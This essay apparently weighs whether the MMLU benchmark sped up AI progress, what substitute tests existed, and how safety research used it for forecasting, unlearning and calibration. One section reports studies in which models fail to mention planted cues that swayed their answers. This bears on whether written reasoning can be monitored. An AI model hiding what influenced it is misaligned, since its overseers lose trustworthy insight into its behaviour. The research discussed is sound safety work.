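The standard test in 2020 was *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which averaged scores on eight language tasks, such as answering a yes-or-no question about a short passage or working out whom a pronoun refers to. People scored 89.8, and the best model the team tried scored 71.5. Five months later, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported a score of 88.9 for Google's T5. The model in *DeBERTa* (2020) passed the human score by a tenth of a point on December 29, 2020. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) suggested that SuperGLUE might need a harder replacement, so the demand for one was clear within months of MMLU's release. SuperGLUE also didn't test specialised knowledge, because its creators deliberately left out tasks that required it, such as reading medical notes.

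HellaSwag, also from 2019, tests everyday common sense. The model reads the start of a video caption or a how-to article and picks the most plausible of four endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (*HellaSwag*, 2019) had a language model write the wrong endings and repeatedly replaced those that a second model could easily spot. People scored 95.6% and the best model 47.3%. A year later the best score was 85.6%, which Hendrycks and colleagues counted as nearing human level. That was slightly overstated, since ten points remained and GPT-4 closed the gap only in 2023. But HellaSwag was bad at separating the leading models. DeepMind's Gopher and a rival model with almost twice as many parameters scored within 0.2 points of each other.

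Two other tests already measured factual knowledge. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts. People who could consult documents answered 80% correctly, and the best early system answered 40%. OpenAI gave GPT-3 the questions without any documents, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training, and it got 71.2%. It got only 29.9% on the second test, Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Both tests were less convenient than MMLU because the model writes out its answer and the tester has to allow for different wordings. High scores on trivia questions would also alarm few people.

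These tests had more room for improvement than their record scores suggest, because most of the records belonged to models fine-tuned for one particular test. GPT-3, by contrast, saw only a few examples in its prompt. The table compares the two approaches, using figures from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). RACE is a set of English reading exams for school students.

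| Test | Best other model, 2020 | GPT-3, 2020 | GPT-4, 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 89.0 | 71.8 | not reported | 89.8 |
| HellaSwag | 85.6 | 79.3 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| TriviaQA | 68.0 | 71.2 | not reported | 80 |
| ARC (harder questions) | 78.5 | 51.5 | 96.3 | not reported |
| RACE (high school) | 90.0 | 46.8 | not reported | 94.2 |
| MMLU | 48.9 | 43.9 | 86.4 | 89.8 (estimate) |

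On the harder ARC questions, scores rose by 45 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4, slightly more than on MMLU, though OpenAI probably asked the questions in a different format. On the high school part of RACE, Gopher scored 71.6%, almost 25 points above GPT-3. A developer who wanted a cheap multiple-choice exam for a general model in 2021 already had these two. MMLU was broader and harder than either, and no specialised model had already set a record on it that made GPT-3 look unimpressive. These are real advantages, but developers could have followed much of the progress of those years with ARC and RACE.

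### BIG-bench and professional exams

BIG-bench was the most ambitious alternative, and it left models plenty of room to improve. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, including logic puzzles, biology problems and tests of social bias. The main BIG-bench paper came out in 2022, but DeepMind was using 62 of the tasks by December 2021, 15 months after MMLU's release. Its paper on Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), reported results on those tasks alongside MMLU's 57 subjects.

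BIG-bench was much harder to summarise. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) puts the best models' average at publication below 20, on a scale where human experts should score close to 100. Yet *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) cites a finding from about the same time that the best models beat the average human rater on 65% of the tasks. Both figures can be true because the average rater was not an expert, but a reader who saw only one of them would be misled.

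Researchers soon cut BIG-bench down to 23 tasks, called BIG-Bench Hard, which was about as easy to use as MMLU. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their rules. They dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human score or no simple way to check answers, and tasks on which a model already beat the average rater. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the benchmark's success to its difficulty, simple scoring and wide range of skills. But eight of the tasks offer only two answers, so guessing earns a lot of points, and one task about shapes has a shortcut, because a drawing with three line commands is always a triangle. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% and developers had stopped reporting it. If MMLU had never existed, BIG-Bench Hard could have been the usual headline score from late 2022.

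Any replacement for MMLU would have had to compete with real exams. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that one of OpenAI's models scored about 17 points below human test-takers on the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam. Three months later, OpenAI published GPT-4's results on 34 exams and contests, from biology olympiads to wine-tasting theory. The report's abstract mentions that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score in about the top 10%, but doesn't mention MMLU. OpenAI chose to highlight the bar exam even though it had a good MMLU score, which is strong evidence that a company without MMLU would still have had a result to advertise.

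Real exams are less useful for tracking progress from one model to the next. They use different scales, and people have to grade the essays. GPT-4 got 92% on the introductory sommelier exam and ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming, and there is no sensible way to average those results. Percentiles also depend on who else took the exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among people who took the bar exam in July and at the 45th among qualified attorneys. Among attorneys, it was at the 15th percentile on the written parts. A public that relied on headlines about exam results would have had a more vivid but less accurate idea of AI progress than MMLU gave.

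### What higher scores would have rewarded

If developers had spent their effort on another test, they would have built slightly different models, but nobody has measured how different. The table's judgments are inferences from what each test contains and from the experiments on training data. The table includes GSM8K and HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021. HumanEval is a set of short Python programming tasks.

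| Test | What hill climbing would probably have rewarded | For safety, compared with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | Close reading, better fine-tuning | Little different, since almost no room was left |
| HellaSwag | Ordinary web text about daily life | Slightly better |
| TriviaQA, Natural Questions | Larger models, or models that can search | Unclear |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning in several steps | Probably worse |
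| Professional exams | The same knowledge, plus essay writing | About the same |
| GSM8K, HumanEval | Mathematical reasoning and working code | Probably worse |

HellaSwag looks slightly better for safety because everyday knowledge, such as how people wash dogs, is less useful for building a weapon than chemistry. Some of the gains might also not have reflected better common sense. Zellers and colleagues examined an earlier version of their test, on which a model called BERT scored 86.7%. When they hid the story and showed only the possible endings, it still scored 74.8%. BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of machine-written text. Developers who chased scores like this would have wasted effort, which is good for anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly. But the scores would also have misled anyone who took them as evidence of common sense.

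TriviaQA is harder to judge. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that TriviaQA scores rise smoothly with model size, so developers could have used it to compare training data even with small models, which is hard to do with MMLU in its usual format. TriviaQA's questions are easier than MMLU's, but hill climbing on them could have been more productive. It could also have encouraged developers to build larger models purely to store more facts.

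Reasoning and coding are more worrying. A model that can follow a long argument and write working programs is much closer to an agent that acts on its own than one that has learned more accounting. It may also help AI companies more with their own research. MMLU may therefore have done some good if it drew effort away from BIG-Bench Hard or HumanEval, though companies had commercial reasons to work on reasoning and coding anyway, as they did with agents.

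The choice of test can also affect how promising an approach looks. Gopher's largest gains over earlier models were in reading comprehension, the humanities, ethics, science and medicine, most of which MMLU covers. Its gains in mathematics, logic and common sense were much smaller. An executive who had seen only the results on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, could easily have concluded that larger models were a poor investment. This is the best reason to think that an exam of academic knowledge sped up AI more than the older tests would have. However, Gopher's large gain on RACE, an older reading comprehension test, weakens this argument, because it would have shown the benefit of scaling even without MMLU.

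### A similar exam from somebody else

Without MMLU, another academic group could plausibly have published a broad exam within a year or two. GPT-3 had shown in May 2020 that a model could attempt a new test without a training set, practice questions were free online, and Hendrycks's team needed only about a month to collect theirs.

The best direct evidence is *EXAMS* (2020), a test that appeared two months after MMLU. It has 24,143 multiple-choice questions from official school-leaving exams, collected by researchers in Bulgaria, Germany and Qatar. The questions cover 24 subjects, including some that MMLU lacks, such as geology. The researchers checked each question by hand and discarded about 17% of those they gathered. Their review of earlier tests doesn't mention MMLU, and two months would have been very little time to copy it, so at least two groups had the idea of a large exam in many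 school subjects at about the same time.

But EXAMS could not simply have replaced MMLU. It was designed to test whether models could carry knowledge from one language to another, and it included training questions for fine-tuning, as older benchmarks did. None of its 16 languages is English, so American companies would have needed an English version. Its questions also stop at the end of high school, so a company that wanted to compare its model with doctors or lawyers would have needed harder ones.

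Later exam-style tests are weaker evidence than they seem that developers would have used a similar test without MMLU. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) contains 8,062 questions from official exams such as the SAT, the American law school admission test and the Chinese college entrance exam. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists others from the same year, including M3Exam, which has 12,313 school exam questions from nine countries. C-Eval, a Chinese exam in 52 subjects, appeared in May 2023. These tests show that many researchers liked the idea, but they all came out at least two and a half years after MMLU, when it was already famous. Zhong and colleagues discuss MMLU as a step toward the kind of test they wanted, and about an eighth of their questions come from MATH, Hendrycks's follow-up to MMLU.

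AGIEval's other sources are more informative because they show that researchers were turning exams into tests for AI without prompting from MMLU, though usually one profession at a time. AGIEval includes mathematics questions for graduate and business school applicants from a 2017 collection and Chinese legal questions from one published in 2020. It also draws on another set of questions from China's civil service exam. Even without MMLU, Zhong and colleagues would still have wanted a public alternative to the exams in OpenAI's GPT-4 report, because outsiders could not inspect those questions and answers.

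Without MMLU, the chance that somebody would have published a comparable exam in English by September 2022 seems better than even, perhaps 60%, because SuperGLUE was saturated and GPT-3 was available. Nobody published a similar English exam in 2021 or 2022, but MMLU was free and far from saturated, so there was little reason to make another. The chance that companies would have adopted such an exam as widely as MMLU is lower, since most good benchmarks never become famous.

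### Private tests, or an earlier turn to code and reasoning

Companies might instead have relied more on tests that outsiders never see, some of which they already had. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also asked people to compare GPT-4's answers with GPT-3.5's on 5,214 user prompts, and they preferred GPT-4's 70.2% of the time. Companies can use measurements like these to guide their work at least as well as they can use an exam.

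Private testing is probably the worst of the likely alternatives for safety. Companies would have improved their models almost as fast, and the public would have known less about their progress. Companies probably wouldn't have kept every result private, though, because they want customers and investors to know when their models are good. Even a company that keeps its best measurements private will publish something flattering, as OpenAI did with the bar exam.

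The remaining possibility is that developers would have turned earlier to reasoning, code or agents. Tests of the first two were available by 2021 and left a lot of room for improvement. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores rose by 16 points on MMLU, 19 on HumanEval and 35 on GSM8K. GPT-4 still failed a third of the HumanEval tasks, so Labenz's recollection that it easily beat every benchmark except MMLU is too strong. OpenAI also included part of GSM8K's training questions in GPT-4's pretraining data. It was evidently willing to train directly for a reasoning test while MMLU was at its most popular, which suggests that MMLU was not delaying work on reasoning.

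Without MMLU, developers might have paid less attention to mathematics, because its results prompted MATH. Other people would still have written mathematics tests, as GSM8K shows, but the time spent on MMLU did not necessarily all come at the expense of reasoning.

Agent benchmarks are the least likely to have received attention much sooner without MMLU. A model has to be fairly capable before it can carry out a long task at all, and GPT-3 would not have been a useful agent in 2021 even if MMLU had not existed. When every model scores zero on a benchmark, developers can't use it to tell which changes improve a model.

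Without MMLU, companies would most likely have reported a mixture of other tests. In 2021 these would have been HellaSwag, ARC, RACE and some BIG-bench tasks. By 2023 companies would have added BIG-Bench Hard, tests of mathematics and code, a few professional exams, and perhaps a broad exam from an academic group. They reported most of these anyway, alongside MMLU.

### Whether replaceability clears MMLU

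People often defend work that might speed up AI by saying that someone else would have built it anyway. This is a fairly good defence of MMLU, but it reduces the credit for MMLU's benefits by a similar share as the blame for its harm.

MMLU's net effect depends on when a substitute would have arrived and how good it would have been. Suppose that MMLU separated the leading models for 42 months, until early 2024, and that after the first 15 months other tests could have replaced 80% of its influence. If that influence was spread evenly over the period, about 49% of it, or (15 + 0.2 × 27) / 42, would not have occurred without MMLU. But developers seem to have given the benchmark little attention at first. When DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, the best earlier score it listed was still the 48.9% from the original paper. If all of the acceleration came after that point, only 20% of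 it was due to MMLU. An estimate of 8 days of acceleration, made without accounting for substitutes, would shrink to about 4 days on the first assumption and 1.6 on the second.

If developers could have used other tests instead, MMLU's benefits and harms were both smaller than they would otherwise seem. If all of them shrink by the same fraction, the net effect is smaller, but a good effect stays good and a bad one stays bad. The availability of other tests can change the verdict only if it reduces some effects more than others.

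The authors' standing is the benefit that a substitute for MMLU was least likely to have supplied, because if other people had written the famous exam, they would have received the reputation that went to Hendrycks and his co-authors. In the ledger's invented figures, MMLU has benefits of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.002 percentage points, the last from standing, and its 8 days of acceleration do 0.008 points of harm. If there would have been no substitute, MMLU breaks even. If a substitute would have supplied half of everything except the standing, the benefits fall to 0.005 points and the harm to 0.004, which leaves MMLU ahead by 0.001. This assumes that the authors used their standing well and would not have gained it some other way.

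The case for MMLU is also stronger if developers would otherwise have used private tests. Those tests would have given developers most of the value they got from MMLU but given the public almost none, so MMLU would deserve little blame for speeding up AI development and most of the credit for what the public learned from it.

If developers would otherwise have used a better-designed test, that would count against MMLU. Wang and colleagues kept SuperGLUE's test answers private and limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month. An exam run under those rules would have been harder to contaminate and less convenient for hill climbing, and outsiders would still have seen the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues put MMLU's answers online, which made it easier for everyone to use, including developers. But EXAMS and AGIEval published their answers too, so the exam developers would have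 used instead of MMLU would probably have been just as open.

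## What safety research and forecasting gained from MMLU

Safety researchers have used MMLU to track AI progress and to supply questions for experiments on how models behave. Tracking progress is useful only if the results reach people who will act on them, but an experiment can be useful even if few people hear about it, because it may lead to better ways of controlling models.

### Predicting the scores

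Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of MMLU's authors, made the most careful attempt to learn from its scores. In August 2021 his research group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MMLU, MATH, a video recognition test, and a robustness test that uses photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, subtly altered to fool the model.

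| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The platform limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which may partly explain the miss on MMLU. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was about a 40% chance that his range would have included the MMLU result without that limit. The pay was also low, at about $20 per person for each question.

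The contest changed Steinhardt's expectations twice. In 2021 the forecasters predicted faster progress than he did, and he raised his own estimate of how far AI would advance in the next four years. A year later, progress in mathematics and exam knowledge had also been faster than the forecasters predicted. He also worried that progress was slower than predicted only in robustness, the one safety property in the contest, though a single benchmark is weak evidence about safety in general.

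Steinhardt then made his own prediction. In July 2022, Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, gave a median of 82% for MMLU in June 2023. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. MMLU scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. At three quarters of that pace, they would rise 1.2 × 12 × 0.75 = 10.8 points in a year.
2. Google's Minerva, a model trained on technical writing, scored 75.0% on MMLU's 19 science and mathematics subjects. Chinchilla, which held the overall record of 67.5%, scored 54.9% on them. A model with both sets of strengths would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points and score 74.2%.
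3. Adding a year of progress to 74.2% gives 85%, while adding about 5 points for improvements that were already in sight gives 79%. He leaned toward 83%, then went down slightly because there was an 18% chance that nobody would publish a new leading language model.

Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% was at the 66th percentile of his forecast, so he was a little low but well within his range. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly again. Their median had been 72.5% when Steinhardt wrote his prediction, and he had already called it too low because combining the strengths of two existing models would beat it.

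Steinhardt also predicted that the gains would come from general improvements to language models, mainly scaling, because he saw nothing "special" about MMLU that would make developers work on it in particular. He later judged that this was right. This supports MMLU's value as a source of information in those years, because a score that rises without special effort is a better sign of general progress. Practice with the format made the later scores of open models less informative.

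Outsiders also learned MMLU results late. A forecaster who commented on Steinhardt's review had skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

A larger tournament in 2022 asked 169 people about threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts gave the MMLU outcome that occurred a probability of 25%, and the superforecasters gave it 7.2%. But across all the questions resolved so far, people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so it did not help in deciding whose estimates of catastrophe to trust.

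Open Philanthropy pointed out that, in the same tournament, experts who were worried about AI and experts who were sceptical made the same forecasts for MMLU and MATH. They disagreed about what high scores would mean for the world, and no MMLU result could settle that disagreement.

Even without MMLU, Steinhardt's contest would have shown that forecasters underestimated AI progress, because their forecasts were too low by 38 points on MATH and by only 10 on MMLU. However, MMLU's results had prompted the creation of MATH, so MMLU deserves some credit for revealing the larger error.

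### A condition for general AI

MMLU is also part of a widely quoted forecast of when AI will match people in general ability. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked Metaculus users *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020). To count, a single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, and score at least 90% on MMLU with no subject below 75%. Barnett opened the question in August 2020, shortly before MMLU came out, so either somebody added the MMLU condition later or he knew about the test in advance.

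The condition turned the vague idea of competence in many fields into something anyone could check. But MMLU's faulty questions can make the minimum score for a subject hard to reach even for a model that knows the subject. Gema and colleagues found faults in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A model that knew all of virology, and happened to agree with the answer key on half of the faulty questions, would score 43 + 28.5 = 71.5% and fail. To pass, it would have to guess or memorise mistakes in the key.

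The MMLU condition proved easier to meet than the others. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields*, posted by the user isinlor (2020), resolved on June 20, 2025, but in October 2025 the estimate for general AI was still October 2033. By early December 2026, the Metaculus estimate was April 15, 2030, more than three years earlier. Leading models were already near MMLU's ceiling when the estimate moved, so MMLU scores can hardly have been the cause.

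### Whether anyone changed course

The clearest documented case of MMLU affecting an expert's timeline is Ajeya Cotra's. Her forecasts of AI progress were already influential when she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). One of her reasons was that scores in Steinhardt's contest had risen faster than forecasters predicted, which she thought called for some adjustment. Most of that surprise came from MMLU and MATH. She also had several other reasons, so MMLU probably explains a small part of the change. Another forecaster, who moved to a median of about 2050 in 2022, mentioned MATH as a reason.

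A public bet on AI timelines also used MMLU, though it may be a weaker example than it first seems. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against the view that extremely dangerous AI could be three to seven years away. A score above 80% on every MMLU subject was one of the milestones that would count against them. Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after OpenAI announced GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

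But Barnett had already changed his mind, and MMLU was not among the reasons he listed. In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he mentioned his experience with ChatGPT, a forecasting model he had built, the returns to scaling, and that almost everyone else was updating the same way. He later admitted choosing the MMLU milestone carelessly. He had thought guessing would give 20% instead of 25%, and decided on reflection that a score of 80% would not show much competence in any subject.

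Barnett also explained that exam results gave him little evidence about when AI would radically transform human life. His median forecast for general AI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if the term meant scoring very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming human life. The 22-year gap between the new dates shows that he didn't treat exam success as a sign of imminent upheaval.

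There seems to be no documented case of an MMLU score changing a law or leading a company to take more precautions. Officials and executives don't always record what persuaded them, so it may have happened. But the people who designed precautions usually chose other measurements. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models mainly according to how much computation was used to train them. To test whether a model could gather resources and avoid being shut down, an early version of Anthropic's safety policy relied on practical tasks that would take a human expert about two to eight hours.

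Open Philanthropy went further and ruled out tests similar to MMLU when it invited proposals for the agent benchmarks that Cotra had asked her colleagues about. It wanted tasks so consequential that a sceptic would become more worried if models succeeded and a worried expert would become less worried if they failed. Tests made up of self-contained questions did not qualify, because people with different starting assumptions drew different conclusions from the same score.

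### Planted cues

MMLU has been more clearly useful as a source of questions. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and safety researchers hope to catch bad intentions by reading it. This works only if the written reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether models' explanations disclose what influenced their answers. They added a misleading cue to MMLU questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the cue made a model switch its answer to D, they checked whether its explanation described the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. The other non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also described the influence much less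 reliably than the reasoning models.

These results are encouraging for reasoning models but not good enough to rely on, because R1 still failed to mention the cue in about two cases out of five. Chua and Evans also note that they measured only one kind of faithfulness. A model that mentions a professor's opinion might still leave out something it had a reason to hide.

This line of research would have lost very little without MMLU. The benchmark suits this experiment because its questions have a few fixed options, which makes a switch easy to detect, and are hard enough that a model can be talked out of its answer. Plenty of other tests also have these features. Miles Turpin and colleagues had already run a similar experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using BIG-Bench Hard and a test of social bias.

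### Removing dangerous knowledge

MMLU was harder to replace in research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge without making it worse at everything else. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, along with a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text while keeping its processing of ordinary text the same.

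When they applied the method to Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, its score on the hazardous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. An older method lowered the biology score by just 4 points and the MMLU score by about 13. The MMLU scores let researchers distinguish a model that had lost specific knowledge from one that had become worse at everything, which they could not do from the hazardous questions alone.

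Another general test could have supplied the overall comparison, but MMLU also covers subjects close to the dangerous ones. The researchers could see that the model had kept its general knowledge of biology and computer science but had lost too much introductory virology and computer security, which HellaSwag or ARC would not have shown. Unfortunately, the virology scores, which this research needs most, are also MMLU's least reliable, because that subject has the most faulty questions.

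Passing both tests didn't prove that the knowledge was gone. Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the hazardous ability. The model had evidently kept much of the knowledge and stopped using it. Multiple-choice scores measure what a model answers under normal conditions, but safety researchers also need to know what an attacker could get out of the model.

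### Whether models know what they know

A model is safer to rely on if its confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Multiple-choice tests make this easy to check because the model assigns a probability to each option.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration worse. MMLU was only one of several tests they used. To train models to predict whether they would know an answer, the researchers relied heavily on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

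OpenAI ran a similar check on part of MMLU for its GPT-4 report and found that training on human feedback, which made the model more pleasant to use, also made its confidence less trustworthy. Before that training, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average (a calibration error of 0.007). Afterwards, the difference was about seven points (0.074). MMLU was convenient for this check because it covers so many subjects, but OpenAI could have found the same problem with any large set of multiple-choice questions.

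Overall, MMLU saved safety researchers time and gave them a common standard for comparing results. It was distinctively useful mainly for work that needed a wide range of subjects, such as unlearning.

### Scores that mislead

MMLU could also mislead people about AI. Google claimed, for example, that Gemini had outperformed human experts, but the model's 90.0% was only 0.2 points above an expert score that Hendrycks and colleagues had partly guessed. The standard error at that level is about 0.25 points, so chance could explain the lead even if the expert score were exact.

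Google also got its 90.0% with an unusual method, in which Gemini wrote 32 solutions to each question and gave the most common answer if enough of them agreed. With the standard five worked examples, Gemini scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Google's technical report included both Gemini scores, but the public heard the announcement about experts.

Such claims can cause alarm or complacency. Some readers will conclude that AI can already do a doctor's or a lawyer's job. Others will notice that it can't and take later warnings less seriously. It is hard to say how many people reacted in each way.

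A more serious danger is that regulators could mistake a thorough test of knowledge for one of safety. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared popular benchmarks with the risks listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. They reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and MMLU was the only benchmark on their list that all five had used. Only two had used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

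The researchers then had an AI model sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capability or tendency each one tested. They checked its judgments against a sample of 597 questions people had labelled. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned its reliability. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

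They counted 115,700 questions in MMLU, which has 15,908. Their total matches a widely used download that includes almost 100,000 practice questions from other tests, so most of the questions they counted probably aren't part of MMLU. This could distort the percentages, but it can't explain the zeros, since a larger collection had more chances to include a relevant question.

The zeros are partly a result of which benchmarks Prandi and colleagues chose to examine. They left out coding benchmarks, which are more relevant than exams to whether a model could do AI research. Companies also test for dangerous abilities in private. Still, the finding suggests that a long list of high scores in a company's report doesn't mean someone has checked the model for the worst dangers. A regulator can learn something from MMLU about whether a model knows enough to be dangerous, but almost nothing about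 whether it would try to escape control.

There is no clear record of a regulator or company approving a model because of its MMLU score. There is therefore about as little direct evidence that MMLU gave false reassurance as that it led to better policy.

### Law and morality

Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that better scores on MMLU's law and morality subjects would help with alignment. Leading models must have improved on most of these subjects by the time they averaged about 90% on the benchmark, but it's much less clear that this made them behave better.

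Some of the improvement on Moral Scenarios may not reflect better moral judgment. Each question contains two statements, so a model that judges each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions right. At 90% per statement, it gets 81%. A 10-point improvement in judgment therefore raises the score by 17 points, and practice with the format could raise it further.

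The planted cues are better evidence about behaviour. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, but Chua and Evans found that it and other models were much less reliable than reasoning models at admitting what had influenced them. Legal knowledge does not guarantee good behaviour either, because it is as useful for getting around a law as for obeying it.

Moral and legal knowledge can still help developers align a model. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then learns from the results. A model that didn't understand the principles could not do this. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that such knowledge matters, but MMLU probably did little to supply it, because models learned most of what they knew about right and wrong from pretraining text that developers were already collecting.

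## Whether the authors' later safety work offset any acceleration

Several of MMLU's authors went on to do well-known work on AI safety. Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, organised a public warning about extinction and helped draft a California bill on advanced AI. Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that investigates how AI models behave. Someone who thinks MMLU sped up AI could still argue that it made its authors influential and that they have since reduced risk by more than the test increased it.

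For this to work, MMLU must have raised its authors' standing, and the standing must have given them influence they would otherwise have lacked. They must also have used the influence to lower the risk of catastrophe, by more than the acceleration raised it. The value of standing in the ledger is therefore a product:

*value of standing = (chance of the influence with MMLU − chance without it) × risk reduction from the influence*

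Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the authors' influence lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, and that they had a 90% chance of gaining that influence with MMLU and an 80% chance without it. The standing they gained from MMLU then lowered the probability by an average of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 points, as in the ledger's example. Eight days of acceleration at 0.001 points per day would raise it by 0.008 points, four times as much. Standing alone could offset that only if MMLU had raised the chance of influence by 40 percentage points instead of 10, or if the influence had lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.08 points instead of 0.02. Only the part of the authors' safety work that depended on MMLU counts in its favour.

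### What the authors were known for

Hendrycks was still a doctoral student when MMLU came out, about two years before the Center for AI Safety existed, and he already had a reputation from other work. His first paper, in 2016, introduced GELU, a function that determines how much of its total input an artificial neuron passes on. A common function at the time passed on nothing when the total was negative and all of it when the total was positive. GELU replaces that abrupt change at zero with a smooth curve. Hendrycks says that GELU and a close relative are now the main choice in leading models.

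When The Cognitive Revolution interviewed Dan Hendrycks in September 2024, GELU was still his most cited paper. His second most cited was a 2019 robustness benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers handle degraded pictures. MMLU was third at best, even though it was near the height of its fame. Citations are an imperfect guide to influence, since a politician or an executive is more likely to have heard of a test that companies advertise than of a function inside a neural network.

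Short biographies follow a similar pattern. The biography *Dan Hendrycks* from MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, lists GELU first, then robustness, then MMLU, and the World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks* uses nearly the same order. *Community Perspective* from AI2050, a fellowship programme that funds Hendrycks's research, mentions influential benchmarks without naming any. A 2023 TIME profile omits MMLU, as does SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), written for a conference in Singapore. LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* gives the test more prominence, describing him as the designer of the most common benchmark for measuring AI capabilities, but it first mentions *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda that he co-wrote.

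Funders didn't mention the test in their stated reasons either. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million for the Center in November 2022, citing its technical research and field-building. It provided another $4.03 million in April 2023, and in October Open Philanthropy (2023) made an "exit grant" of $1.87 million to cover about one more year. Grant notices are brief, so the omission proves little. It is more telling that Open Philanthropy, Hendrycks's largest known funder, was already paying for his fellowship when MMLU came out, so the test couldn't have influenced its initial decision to support him.

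Much of MMLU's publicity also came too late to explain its authors' early influence:

| Date | MMLU | Hendrycks and the Center |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Release | Hendrycks is a doctoral student |
| November 2022 | Known mainly to researchers | First large grant to the Center |
| March 2023 | OpenAI reports GPT-4's score | |
| May 2023 | | Statement on AI Risk |
| July 2023 | | Musk launches xAI, with Hendrycks as safety adviser |
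| December 2023 | Google advertises 90.0% | |
| 2024 | Meta's chief executive quotes a score | California bill; advisory role at Scale AI |
| January 2025 | | Humanity's Last Exam |

The test could have helped Hendrycks's reputation among AI researchers from about 2021, when DeepMind began reporting it, and with a wider audience from 2023. It therefore more plausibly contributed to what he did from 2024 onward than to the Center's founding. The ten-point difference in the invented example seems reasonable for his early influence, though perhaps too large.

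### The Statement on AI Risk

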